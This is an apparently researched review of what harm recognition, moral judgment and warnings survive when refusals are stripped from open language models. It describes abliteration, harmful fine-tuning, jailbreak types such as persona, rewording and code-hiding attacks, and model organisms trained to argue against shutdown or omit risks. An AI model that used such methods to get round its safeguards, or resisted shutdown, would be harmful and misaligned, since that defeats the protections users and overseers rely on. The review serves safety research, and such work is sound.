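# What harmless behavior remains in language models whose refusals have been removed

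## What is removed when a model stops refusing

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A refusal is an answer that declines a request, with or without giving reasons. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then edit or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The hosting site Hugging Face has over 6,000 models with one popular kind of edit, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

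A stripped model is one whose refusals have been removed, by any method. Researchers use stripped models as starting points for experiments on misalignment, so it matters what else was removed along with the refusals. A stripped model may still call a request wrong, attach a warning to its answer, or behave decently when nobody asks for anything harmful. These are examples of residual harmlessness, which is any remaining tendency to recognize, discourage, avoid or disown harm.

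### How training produces refusals

Developers first pretrain a model to predict an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Developers then post-train it, first on example conversations and then on pairs of answers in which one ranks above the other. The model learns to refuse in both stages of post-training, because the assistant politely refuses harmful requests in some of the example conversations, and the refusal ranks above the compliant answer in some of the pairs.

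In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a typical open training mixture, the one behind the Olmo 3 models. It has 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, followed by 270,000 ranked pairs of responses, 26,000 of them on safety. They report that the safety data deals mostly with misuse, such as dangerous capabilities and toxic content, and much less with deception or power-seeking by the model itself. This kind of training therefore mainly covers harmful requests from users.

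Harmlessness was a broader goal than refusal from the start. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* traces it to a 2021 Anthropic paper that called for assistants to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", three character traits that refusing bad requests only partly expresses. Refusal can also be entirely separate from moral judgment. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measured how often models whose refusals had not been removed help a user get around a rule that is unjust, absurd or otherwise without force. When an illegitimate authority had imposed the rule, Grok-4 helped in 70.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 53.9%, and two versions of GPT-5.4 in 7.0%. The GPT-5.4 figure seems unlikely to reflect a considered view of who was in the wrong.

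### Five things a model may do with a harmful request

It helps to separate five behaviors, since each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Represent the request as harmful. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. A researcher can detect this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations.
2. Judge it wrong. When someone asks for a rating or an opinion of the request, the model's answer condemns it.
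3. Warn about it. The answer contains a caution or an objection. If the harmful content follows anyway, that is hedged compliance.
4. Decline to act. The answer is a refusal.
5. Describe itself as harmless. When someone asks what the model is like or what it would do, it produces the description of an assistant that avoids harm.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) first has a model rate a request's harm from 1 to 5 and predict whether it will refuse. It then gives the model the same request in a fresh conversation and grades the answer on a four-level scale from full refusal to full compliance. The rating, the prediction and the answer need not agree. A model could give a request the top harm rating, predict a refusal and then comply, and a count of refusals would record only the compliance.

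### Three routes to a stripped model

Abliteration removes refusal by editing a model's weights or activations, without retraining it on harmful data. The edit usually deletes a refusal direction. The model's activations for each request form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Requests it refuses tend to lie to one side of requests it answers, and the refusal direction is the direction along which the two groups differ. After the edit, the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

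In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga. They scored answers for stock refusal phrases and, with a separate classifier, for unsafe content, but neither score measures the models' values.

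Arditi and colleagues also left open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. Abliteration acts directly on refusal through an internal representation. If models encode harm and refusal separately, as some earlier work that Arditi and colleagues cite maintains, the representation of harm could remain largely intact. The edit does not target judgments, warnings or self-descriptions, though these may change as side effects. In one small trial, an edited Llama 3 model sorted a list of requests into those it would accept and those it would reject just as the original had, but gave incoherent reasons.

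Harmful fine-tuning further trains a model on example answers that comply with harmful requests. These answers usually comply without objection, so the training makes the model less likely both to decline and to warn. The examples need not mention right and wrong or what the model is, but what the model says about these can still change. Training on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes causes broad misbehavior, which is called emergent misalignment. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful fine-tuning with abliteration and found that abliteration better preserved the quality of answers to ordinary questions. It also cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

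The remaining method is to train a model, often a base model, to follow instructions using conversations from which a filter has removed every refusal. A base model has no safety training to undo. This tuning never teaches the model to decline, but it can still teach the model to give warnings if the filter misses them. The model keeps whatever it learned about harm in pretraining.

### Helpful-only models and their open substitutes

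Developers also make helpful-only models for internal use. These are trained to answer every request, with no training to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o. OpenAI filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering everything. The main difference from a typical abliterated model is that this version of GPT-4o never learned to refuse, so there was no refusal behavior to remove.

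Even so, a model labeled "helpful-only" or "without guardrails" may still refuse some requests. Wang and colleagues note that their helpful-only o3-mini, a reasoning model, still refuses in some domains. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" models without reporting how often they refused, and that Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused. They add that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, in which case there is no earlier version without refusals and someone has to build one specially.

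Outside researchers mostly cannot get these models. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, cite this as their reason for releasing versions of open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families with refusals removed. The modified versions refused 0–3% of 100 harmful prompts. They suit researchers who build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a misaligned trait so that the trait can be studied. Building model organisms requires training the weights, and researchers often need to read the activations too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for instance, trained five organisms on the open model Qwen3-8B, with traits such as arguing against an AI system's shutdown or leaving out a risk that the user's question had mentioned. Each organism had a control trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers.

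Researchers who train a trait into a model to study it can start from a model whose refusals have been removed, so that refusals do not hide whether the trait took hold. But some harmlessness may remain. If the trait then appears only weakly, the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the training was weak or the remaining harmlessness counteracted it. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the starting model matters. Helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained ones under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, though both became misaligned to a similar degree when fine-tuned on bad advice.

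### Four explanations of what remains

If a model still warns, objects or occasionally refuses after being modified to stop refusing, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same model.

The removal may have been incomplete, which certainly happens. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) applied one abliteration procedure to ten models, and Qwen3 lost none of its refusals. Zhao and Dong's edited Qwen3 models refuse almost nothing, so the procedure was probably the obstacle. How often an edited model refuses can also depend on its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the request. The edited Llama 2 7B of Arditi and colleagues complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% when given its default one, which contains explicit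 safety guidelines. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that refusals are not uniformly harder to remove from newer models, so a model's age alone is a poor guide to how much the removal missed.

If a model still gives warnings or moral judgments because the removal was incomplete, a stronger or different removal should reduce them along with the refusals. If refusals are already close to zero and the warnings or moral judgments hold steady as the removal gets stronger, incomplete removal is a much weaker explanation. A fall in refusals alone cannot settle the question. *Ablating Safety* (2026) treats such a fall as support for only a "surface-removal claim" and compares each edit with a matching random one.

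Alternatively, the behavior may come from pretraining text, in which people condemn crimes and assistants turn down bad orders. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues reported that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Contamination might explain some of these refusals, because recent pretraining data can include filtered or synthetic text and the output of other chatbots. But one of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text from before ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests. Pythia 12B, an older model with openly documented data, refused 13% in a follow-up check. Deleting the refusal direction stopped refusals in the two newer base models but not in LLaMA 1, which suggests that refusals learned from pretraining text do not always depend on a single direction.

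These rates can change easily, though. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), changing the punctuation and spacing at the start of the answer raised a base model's rate of harmful responses from 0.2% to 42.4%. A base model seems able to either refuse or comply, and very small differences in the text can determine which it does.

Better evidence comes from deliberately changing the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and its rate of choosing the misaligned action in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. After both versions went through identical post-training and were prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% without the added documents and 9% with them. Post-training is a different intervention from stripping refusals,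 so this result only hints that the effect would survive stripping.

Agnihotri and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They abliterated small models that differ in the safety content of their pretraining data, using checkpoints from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a project that turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The model trained with all four ingredients (filtered text, harmful passages rewritten as lessons, labels marking harmful text, and refusal dialogues) still refused most of 50 harmful prompts after abliteration. A model with only the filtering and rewriting lost many of its refusals. They conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile kind. However, their series includes no model trained that way, and adding refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made refusals harder to remove, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from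 ordinary chat models such as Llama 3.3.

The pretraining explanation is more likely if a base model that never had safety training shows the same harmless behavior that remains after refusals are removed, or if that behavior varies with the pretraining data when the removal method stays fixed. It is less likely if the post-trained model has the behavior but its base version doesn't.

In that case the harmless behavior may have been trained separately from refusal. Anthropic trains its model Claude with documents about its constitution (a statement of how the model should act), demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning environments. Little of this training needs to take the form of a refusal. OpenAI has trained models on beneficial traits, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports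 that harmful fine-tuning eroded them less.

Two models with the same refusal training but different character training would support this explanation if they kept different residues after the same removal. The explanation would be less likely if deleting the refusal direction also removed the character traits, or if models without character training kept just as much residue. The effects of the two kinds of training may be hard to separate in practice, because character training can itself produce refusals. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives an example of a request that all of its character-trained models refuse and that the open model gpt-oss-20b answers harmfully.

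Finally, the remaining harmless behavior may be an artifact of how it is measured. A judge, which may be a person, a model or a keyword rule, has to label each answer as refusal, compliance or harmful. Agnihotri and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 10 prompts put to 20 systems. The best model judge correlated with the human labels at about 0.98 and a keyword rule at about 0.75. The keyword rule overcounted refusals because it flagged stock disclaimers in ordinary answers, while small model judges often undercounted them when a refusal was indirect or mixed with partial help. Judges can also mislabel harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) added a refusal phrase to the start of harmful answers and found that all seven safety classifiers it reports on then passed some of them as harmless. Hedged compliance often opens with such a phrase, so it could be mistaken for remaining safety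 even when the answer contains all the harmful content.

This explanation is the easiest to check because it needs no new model. If the amount of residue changes when a different judge reads the same answers, at least part of it is an artifact of the judge. If careful human readers find the same warnings and refusals, and the answers do withhold the harmful content, one of the other explanations must account for the residue.

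## Recognition of harm and moral judgment after refusal is removed

When a model whose refusals have been removed complies with a harmful request, its answer doesn't show whether it still represents the request as harmful. Researchers therefore examine its activations, or change them and observe how the output changes. Some also give the model moral questions before and after the removal. Most of this evidence suggests that models still recognize harm after their refusals are removed. But the evidence comes from a handful of fairly small open models, and in one of them the edit that weakened refusal also damaged moral judgment.

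### Separating harm from refusal

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represents refusal or harm. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary data because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

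A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes separate activations for each one. In a chat prompt, a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that refusals depend partly on these closing tokens, so they compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

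At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful requests it went on to accept were close to those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. The activations for harmless requests it refused were close to those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for refused harmful requests at the end of the prompt. So activations at the end of the instruction seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and activations at the end of the prompt seem to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

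The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. Cosine measures its overlap with the refusal direction, and is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 for Llama 2.

A small cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions doesn't prove that they do different things. The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Steering harmless requests along either direction made the models refuse, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing call for opposite words. After each request they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and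 told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the request is to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the verdict. The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the verdict is weaker, because "No" can also express refusal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changes "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, this answer means that the model judges the harmful request to be harmless, which would be a strange effect for a refusal direction. They explain that the direction triggers words that express refusal. That is plausible,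 but then the "No" in the cake example could also be an expression of refusal, and it would be little evidence of the model's verdict.

### Harm signals after harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also examined models' activations after harmful fine-tuning. The models now accepted harmful requests, but the training had barely changed their internal representation of harm, as measured by whether a request's activations grouped with those of harmful or harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build Latent Guard, which classifies requests from the model's own activations, and they report that it is robust to this kind of fine-tuning. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get harmful answers, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

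Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in newer models in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned three models on harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97–98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. Both before and after the fine-tuning, they trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the later layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models.

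However, each fine-tuned model had its own new probe, so the result shows that the activations still contain the distinction, but they may contain it in a different form. An older experiment suggests that the form can change. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in Llama 2 7B Chat and applied it to fine-tuned versions of the model. After training on explicitly harmful examples, the separation was still clear in the middle layers but much poorer in the upper ones. Fine-tuning that instead gave the model a new identity caused no such drop, although both kinds of fine-tuning made the answers about equally harmful, at around 4.5 on a five-point scale.

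These findings conflict less than they seem to. A probe trained on the original model can fail because the information has moved, and a newly trained probe might still find it. Leong and colleagues also measured activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that they group by whether the model refuses. Part of the drop may therefore be the loss of the refusal signal. But if the later layers no longer receive the harm signal in its old form, behaviors that depended on it there, such as adding warnings, could also stop.

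A probe's accuracy also has to be judged against how easy its task was. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to tell politically sensitive questions from neutral ones in nine open models, most of them from Chinese companies. These probes classified their training prompts perfectly, but so did probes for food versus technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of activation values for each, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. On prompts held out of training, probes with real labels scored 73–100% and probes with shuffled labels about 50%, and only this gap shows that the models represent political sensitivity.

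Tian and colleagues did better on this count, because they used 600 requests and tested each probe on requests held out of its training. But all the requests came from one cybersecurity collection, and the probes may have relied partly on wording. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post about the Olmo models, similarly warns that a direction can depend on superficial vocabulary or sentence structure, so high scores on familiar kinds of data can mislead. Frank considers interventions better evidence than any probe score. By that standard, the steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues are the stronger evidence that the harm signal has a causal effect, but their published steering examples involve ordinary chat models, not models whose refusals have been removed.

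### What the decision to refuse depends on

A harm signal is only part of the information a model has about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how much of that information the model uses when deciding whether to refuse. Most of the work uses Olmo 3 because its developer publishes versions from many points in training.

Reblitz-Richardson used three collections of text: short moral stories, fables, and a benchmark of moral judgments called ETHICS. For each collection, the difference between the average activations for moral and neutral text gives one direction, and the three directions span what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace. The subspace forms early in pretraining. Its cosine with the fully trained version was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end. Fine-tuning on example conversations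 then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later post-training left it there.

The evidence suggests that post-training built most of the refusal mechanism but kept most of the moral representation from pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a weak counterpart of the refusal direction from the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction is only 0.155, slightly above chance, since comparable random directions rarely exceed 0.07. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with 0.999 for the moral subspace, but that figure covers only pretraining. The like-for-like figure is 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155.

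This fits the idea that some residual harmlessness comes from pretraining. Abliteration removes a direction that mostly formed after pretraining, so it does not target what the model had already learned about right and wrong. Post-training also matters to the harm signal, however. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, harm directions from late in pretraining steer the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from post-training steer it much more effectively.

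Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching to find out what information a model uses when it decides whether to refuse. The experimenter runs the model on two closely matched requests, such as one about keeping an employer's accounts honestly and one about embezzling, and copies activations from one run into the other. If the model's leaning toward refusal changes, the copied activations carried information that the decision uses. Reblitz-Richardson first copied the full activations, then only the part that lies along a few moral directions, and gradually increased the number of directions. The table gives the share of the full effect that each partial copy reproduced in Olmo 3.

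| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgment keeps changing as the copy includes more moral content. The effect on refusal levels off at about a quarter, close to the 33% that a single harm direction reproduces alone, and about three-quarters of what moves refusal lies outside the moral directions. Refusal in Olmo 3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm cue and other information that isn't moral content in this sense.

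The refusal figures come from only 42 pairs of requests. One overall estimate of the gap between judgment and refusal is 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the gap could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to resolve whether there is a gap. The leveling-off appeared in the original 23 pairs, but the 19 newer pairs were inconclusive by themselves. The test also measures how far activations move along the refusal and judgment directions, not how often the model refuses.

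The result does not hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while a single harm direction reproduced only 59% of the effect on refusal, so refusal in that model draws broadly on moral content. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to say more. For gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning can reverse its refusals, there is only correlational evidence that refusal follows harm.

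### Moral judgment before and after abliteration

Few researchers have given a model the same moral scenarios before and after removing its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson did so with three models, using 48 multiple-choice scenarios. The refusal rates below come from a separate set of harmful requests that were not used to find the refusal direction.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Judgment accuracy before | Judgment accuracy after |
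|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 |

The test has 48 scenarios, so each answer is worth about two percentage points. Olmo gained two correct answers and Qwen lost three. Deleting random directions of the same size can cause changes that large. Olmo's moral judgment therefore seems to have survived the complete loss of its refusals. Qwen's probably did too, but a test this small could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

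After the refusal direction was deleted, Llama gave seven fewer correct answers, with a 95% interval for the drop of 6 to 25 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed at about 0.75 after random deletions and after the deletion of a direction associated with the assistant's tone of voice. When the refusal direction was only half deleted, Llama's judgment had already worsened by four answers, though its refusal rate had not yet fallen from 0.90.

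Llama kept far more of its refusals than the other two models but lost the most moral judgment, which is evidence against treating leftover refusals as a sign of leftover values. In an experiment that starts from this edited Llama, a refusal might come from an incomplete edit, and a poor moral verdict might come from the edit itself.

The effect also depends on how the refusal direction is deleted. The results above come from editing the weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed Olmo's refusal direction from the activations at a single layer, the refusal rate rose from 0.62 to 0.78. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 switched from compliance to refusal and 17 switched the other way. Judgment accuracy on 120 items barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.750. Deleting the refusal direction therefore does not always reduce refusals, and researchers need to confirm that refusals fell before drawing conclusions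 about what survived. On gpt-oss-20b, removing the refusal direction found at the end of the prompt coherently reversed only 4% of refusals, so that model does not provide a comparable before-and-after test.

#### How much a deletion should remove

Geometry gives a rough prediction of how much deleting the refusal direction damages another direction. If both directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is c, the other direction has a part of length |c| along the refusal direction and, by Pythagoras, a perpendicular part of length √(1 − c²). Deleting the refusal direction removes the first part and leaves the second.

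Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between the refusal direction and a moral-judgment direction, which separates moments just before the model approves of something from moments just before it disapproves. The cosine is 0.10 on Olmo, so deleting the refusal direction should leave √(1 − 0.10²), or 99.5%, of the judgment direction's length. The same calculation gives 94.7% for Qwen, whose cosine is 0.32, and 99.7% for Llama, whose cosine is 0.08.

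On this calculation Llama should have lost the least moral judgment, but it lost the most. The overlap between two directions therefore does not predict how much moral judgment survives. One reason is that the cosine describes a single point in the computation, just before the answer starts, whereas a change to the weights affects every token and everything the model computes from it afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson's more specific explanation is that Llama's refusals draw on moral content broadly, so a refusal direction estimated from Llama includes some of that content. This agrees with the patching results, but it rests on one model, and the models in the comparison differ in many other ways.

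The depth of the edit may also matter. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions are most similar in the middle layers and become less similar in the later ones. Reblitz-Richardson edited the same model near the depth where they are most similar, so the edit may have removed part of the harm signal along with refusal, though neither work tests this. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because *HARC* reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, whose judgment suffered much less.

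Overlaps can be much larger than those in the worked example. Frank compared the directions for political sensitivity and safety refusals in models from four companies. The cosine between the two directions was around 0.05 for three of the companies, but reached 0.93 in the early layers for the fourth. With that much overlap, deleting one direction would leave only about 37% of the other. A large overlap is a good reason to expect side effects, but the Llama result shows that a small one doesn't rule them out.

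### Recognition during the answer

The measurements so far were taken before the model starts to answer, but Chua and colleagues also took some while it writes. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, did the same for harmless answers, and used the difference as a harmfulness direction for answers. They got the harmful answers by deleting the model's refusal direction. In the later layers, the new direction points much the same way as the harmfulness direction found in requests, which suggests that harmful answers and harmful requests produce a similar signal.

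They used these directions to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an unmodified model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. When an attack reworded the request, the harm signal was suppressed and the refusal signal remained. A third attack, which hid the request in computer code, suppressed both. Both signals returned once the model was writing its harmful answer, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and moderately for the code attack, but too late to stop it from complying.

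So a model can fail to detect harm in a request and still detect it in its own answer. If this is also true of models whose refusals have been removed, some of them might stop or add a warning partway through an answer, even when their activations showed no sign that the request was harmful. This is an extrapolation, because Chua and colleagues studied jailbroken models and explicitly excluded attacks that edit the weights. A direction based on the difference between harmful and harmless answers may also partly reflect their subject matter.

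They then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, both in the prompt and in the answer. This made jailbreaks succeed between four and five times less often on average, on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The training also included examples of written refusals, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, the result suggests that a harm signal with little influence on behavior can gain more. A model whose refusals have been removed but that still has the harm signal could perhaps begin refusing again if later training happened to reconnect that signal to refusal, which would matter to anyone using the model to build a model organism.

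### Whether recognition amounts to a disposition

A model that can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones retains harmlessness in a weak sense. To have a disposition against harm, it would also have to act differently, at least sometimes, because something is harmful.

The best argument that recognition brings some such disposition is that these representations affect what models do. Zhao and colleagues made a model refuse a harmless request by adding the harmfulness direction. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga and Yu (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in 14 models. They identified the heads that change a model's answer to a moral question and found that models also need these heads when they aren't asked for a judgment. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing these heads reduced the difference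 between acceptable and unacceptable cases by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. If models make moral evaluations without being asked, those evaluations could still influence a stripped model's wording, choice of details or willingness to go further than the user asked.

But Liga and Yu also found that the same heads contribute to every kind of normative judgment they tested, and about as much to the other kinds as to moral judgment. Abliteration may therefore leave intact a general ability to compare conduct with a standard. A model could apply a moral standard accurately without any tendency to follow it.

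In Frank's account of alignment, a model first detects a concept, then a learned policy routes it to a type of response, and then the model generates the text. Removing the political-sensitivity direction stopped censorship in the four models Frank tested, and three of them then gave accurate answers. These three already had the facts, and the removal changed the policy for using them. The fourth often substituted wrong historical events, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the direction. On this account, a model whose refusals have been removed may still detect harm as well as before but have no policy that acts on the detection. However, Frank's evidence concerns political censorship, and refusals of harmful requests may work differently.

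Even models with their refusals intact often detect harm and still comply. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe could read harm from a model's activations with an AUC of 0.946, yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a positive danger signal inside the model and still led to a harmful answer. Reblitz-Richardson found that, before any edit, Olmo complied with 77% of borderline requests when its activations showed recognition of the moral content and 73% when they did not, so recognition did not visibly make it more cautious. After the edit, Olmo complied with every borderline request, while its accuracy on the moral scenarios held steady.

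Correct verdicts are also imperfect evidence of a disposition, because a disposition should be reasonably stable and models' moral verdicts often aren't. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added emotional but irrelevant images and stories to moral test questions and found that they could shift judgments by more than 30%, even in clear-cut cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small changes of wording matter little, but that changing the point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, can change whom the model blames. A forced-choice test hides this kind of variation because it fixes the format.

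Models also change their answers under pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models with nudges toward right and wrong answers. The models were 1.58 times as responsive to correct nudges as to incorrect ones on factual questions, but only 1.04 times as responsive on moral questions, so whether the nudge was right hardly mattered there. GPT-4o gave in to appeals to moral authority 32% of the time after a sentence or two of reasoning and 56% of the time when it could reason at length. A harmful request is also a kind of pressure. If moral verdicts change this easily, a correct answer to a neutral question is a poor guide to what a model without refusals will do when a user wants help with something wrong.

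A model's verdicts can stay the same even if its reasons for them change. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares the moral reasons that people and models give as well as their final labels, and treats accuracy on the labels as only part of the evidence. The edited Llama 3 that sorted requests just as before but gave incoherent reasons would pass a test of labels alone. Stated reasons are also inconclusive, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. Moral questionnaires, which researchers have also given to misaligned models, provide separate evidence about how a model describes its values.

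There is better evidence that models can still recognize harm after their refusals are removed than that this recognition affects what they do. Olmo can lose all its measured refusals and still judge moral scenarios about as well as before, and fine-tuned models that comply with nearly everything still carry a clear harm signal. Neither result shows a model acting differently because of the harm. The 48 scenarios are not requests, so they leave open whether a model without refusals would condemn a request while carrying it out. A better test would be to give such a model pairs of requests that differ only in how harmful they are, without asking it to judge them, and check whether the more harmful ones get more warnings, vaguer details or less complete help.

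## How much refusal remains on standard test prompts

A common check on refusal removal is to give a model the same list of harmful requests before and after the edit, one at a time and in English, and count the refusals. Many edited models still refuse a substantial share of the requests. But the same model can refuse nearly every request after one edit and almost none after another, so the count often depends more on the edit than on the model.

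### Older and newer models under the same edits

The developer of a newer removal method had reported that direction-based abliteration, which deletes one or more refusal directions from a model, increasingly fails on recent models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young tested this on five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and with the newer method, which uses optimization to make a model process harmful requests more like harmless ones.

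Each model then answered 972 harmful requests. Of these, 772 came from four public collections, and the other 200, all requests for malicious code, came from Young's own. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labeled each answer as a refusal or not. The table gives the refusal rates in percent, with the older model first. The direction-based figures are averages over three methods, or four for the small Qwen pair.

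| Pair | No edit | Direction-based edits | Optimization-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

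Across the model pairs, the newer model's leftover refusal after direction-based edits ranged from 1 point lower than the older model's (Mistral Small) to 37 points higher (OLMo). After the optimization-based edit, it ranged from 26 points lower (Gemma) to 34 points higher (the larger Qwen pair). The developer's account fits the Mistral pair badly but fits the OLMo pair well, because the two unedited OLMo models refuse about equally often, and the newer one retains far more refusal than the older one after direction-based edits but not after the optimization-based edit.

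Some of the increases also predate the edits. Before editing, the newer Qwen and Mistral models refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors. Subtracting the pre-edit difference eliminates the larger Qwen pair's increase after direction-based edits, while OLMo's is still 36 points.

Refusal rates differ widely between edits, which the averages don't show. One direction-based edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of the requests, slightly more than with no edit, and another left it refusing 40.4%. The optimization-based edit left it refusing 0.6%, so a different method could remove nearly all the refusals that remained after the first edit.

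Young mentions that training on refusals with more varied openings may explain the OLMo result. Work on a small OLMo 2 model suggests that such training makes deleting a single direction less effective, but Young did not test this on the larger models. If this explanation is right, Olmo 3.1 kept its refusals because of how it learned to phrase them, so they would be weak evidence of how strongly it is disposed against harm.

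### Which requests and which run

Some differences between models depend on the test requests. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused 49 points more of Young's malicious-code requests than the older one did, but 7 points fewer of the public requests. The small overall increase in the table therefore comes entirely from Young's collection. The OLMo increase appears in both sets.

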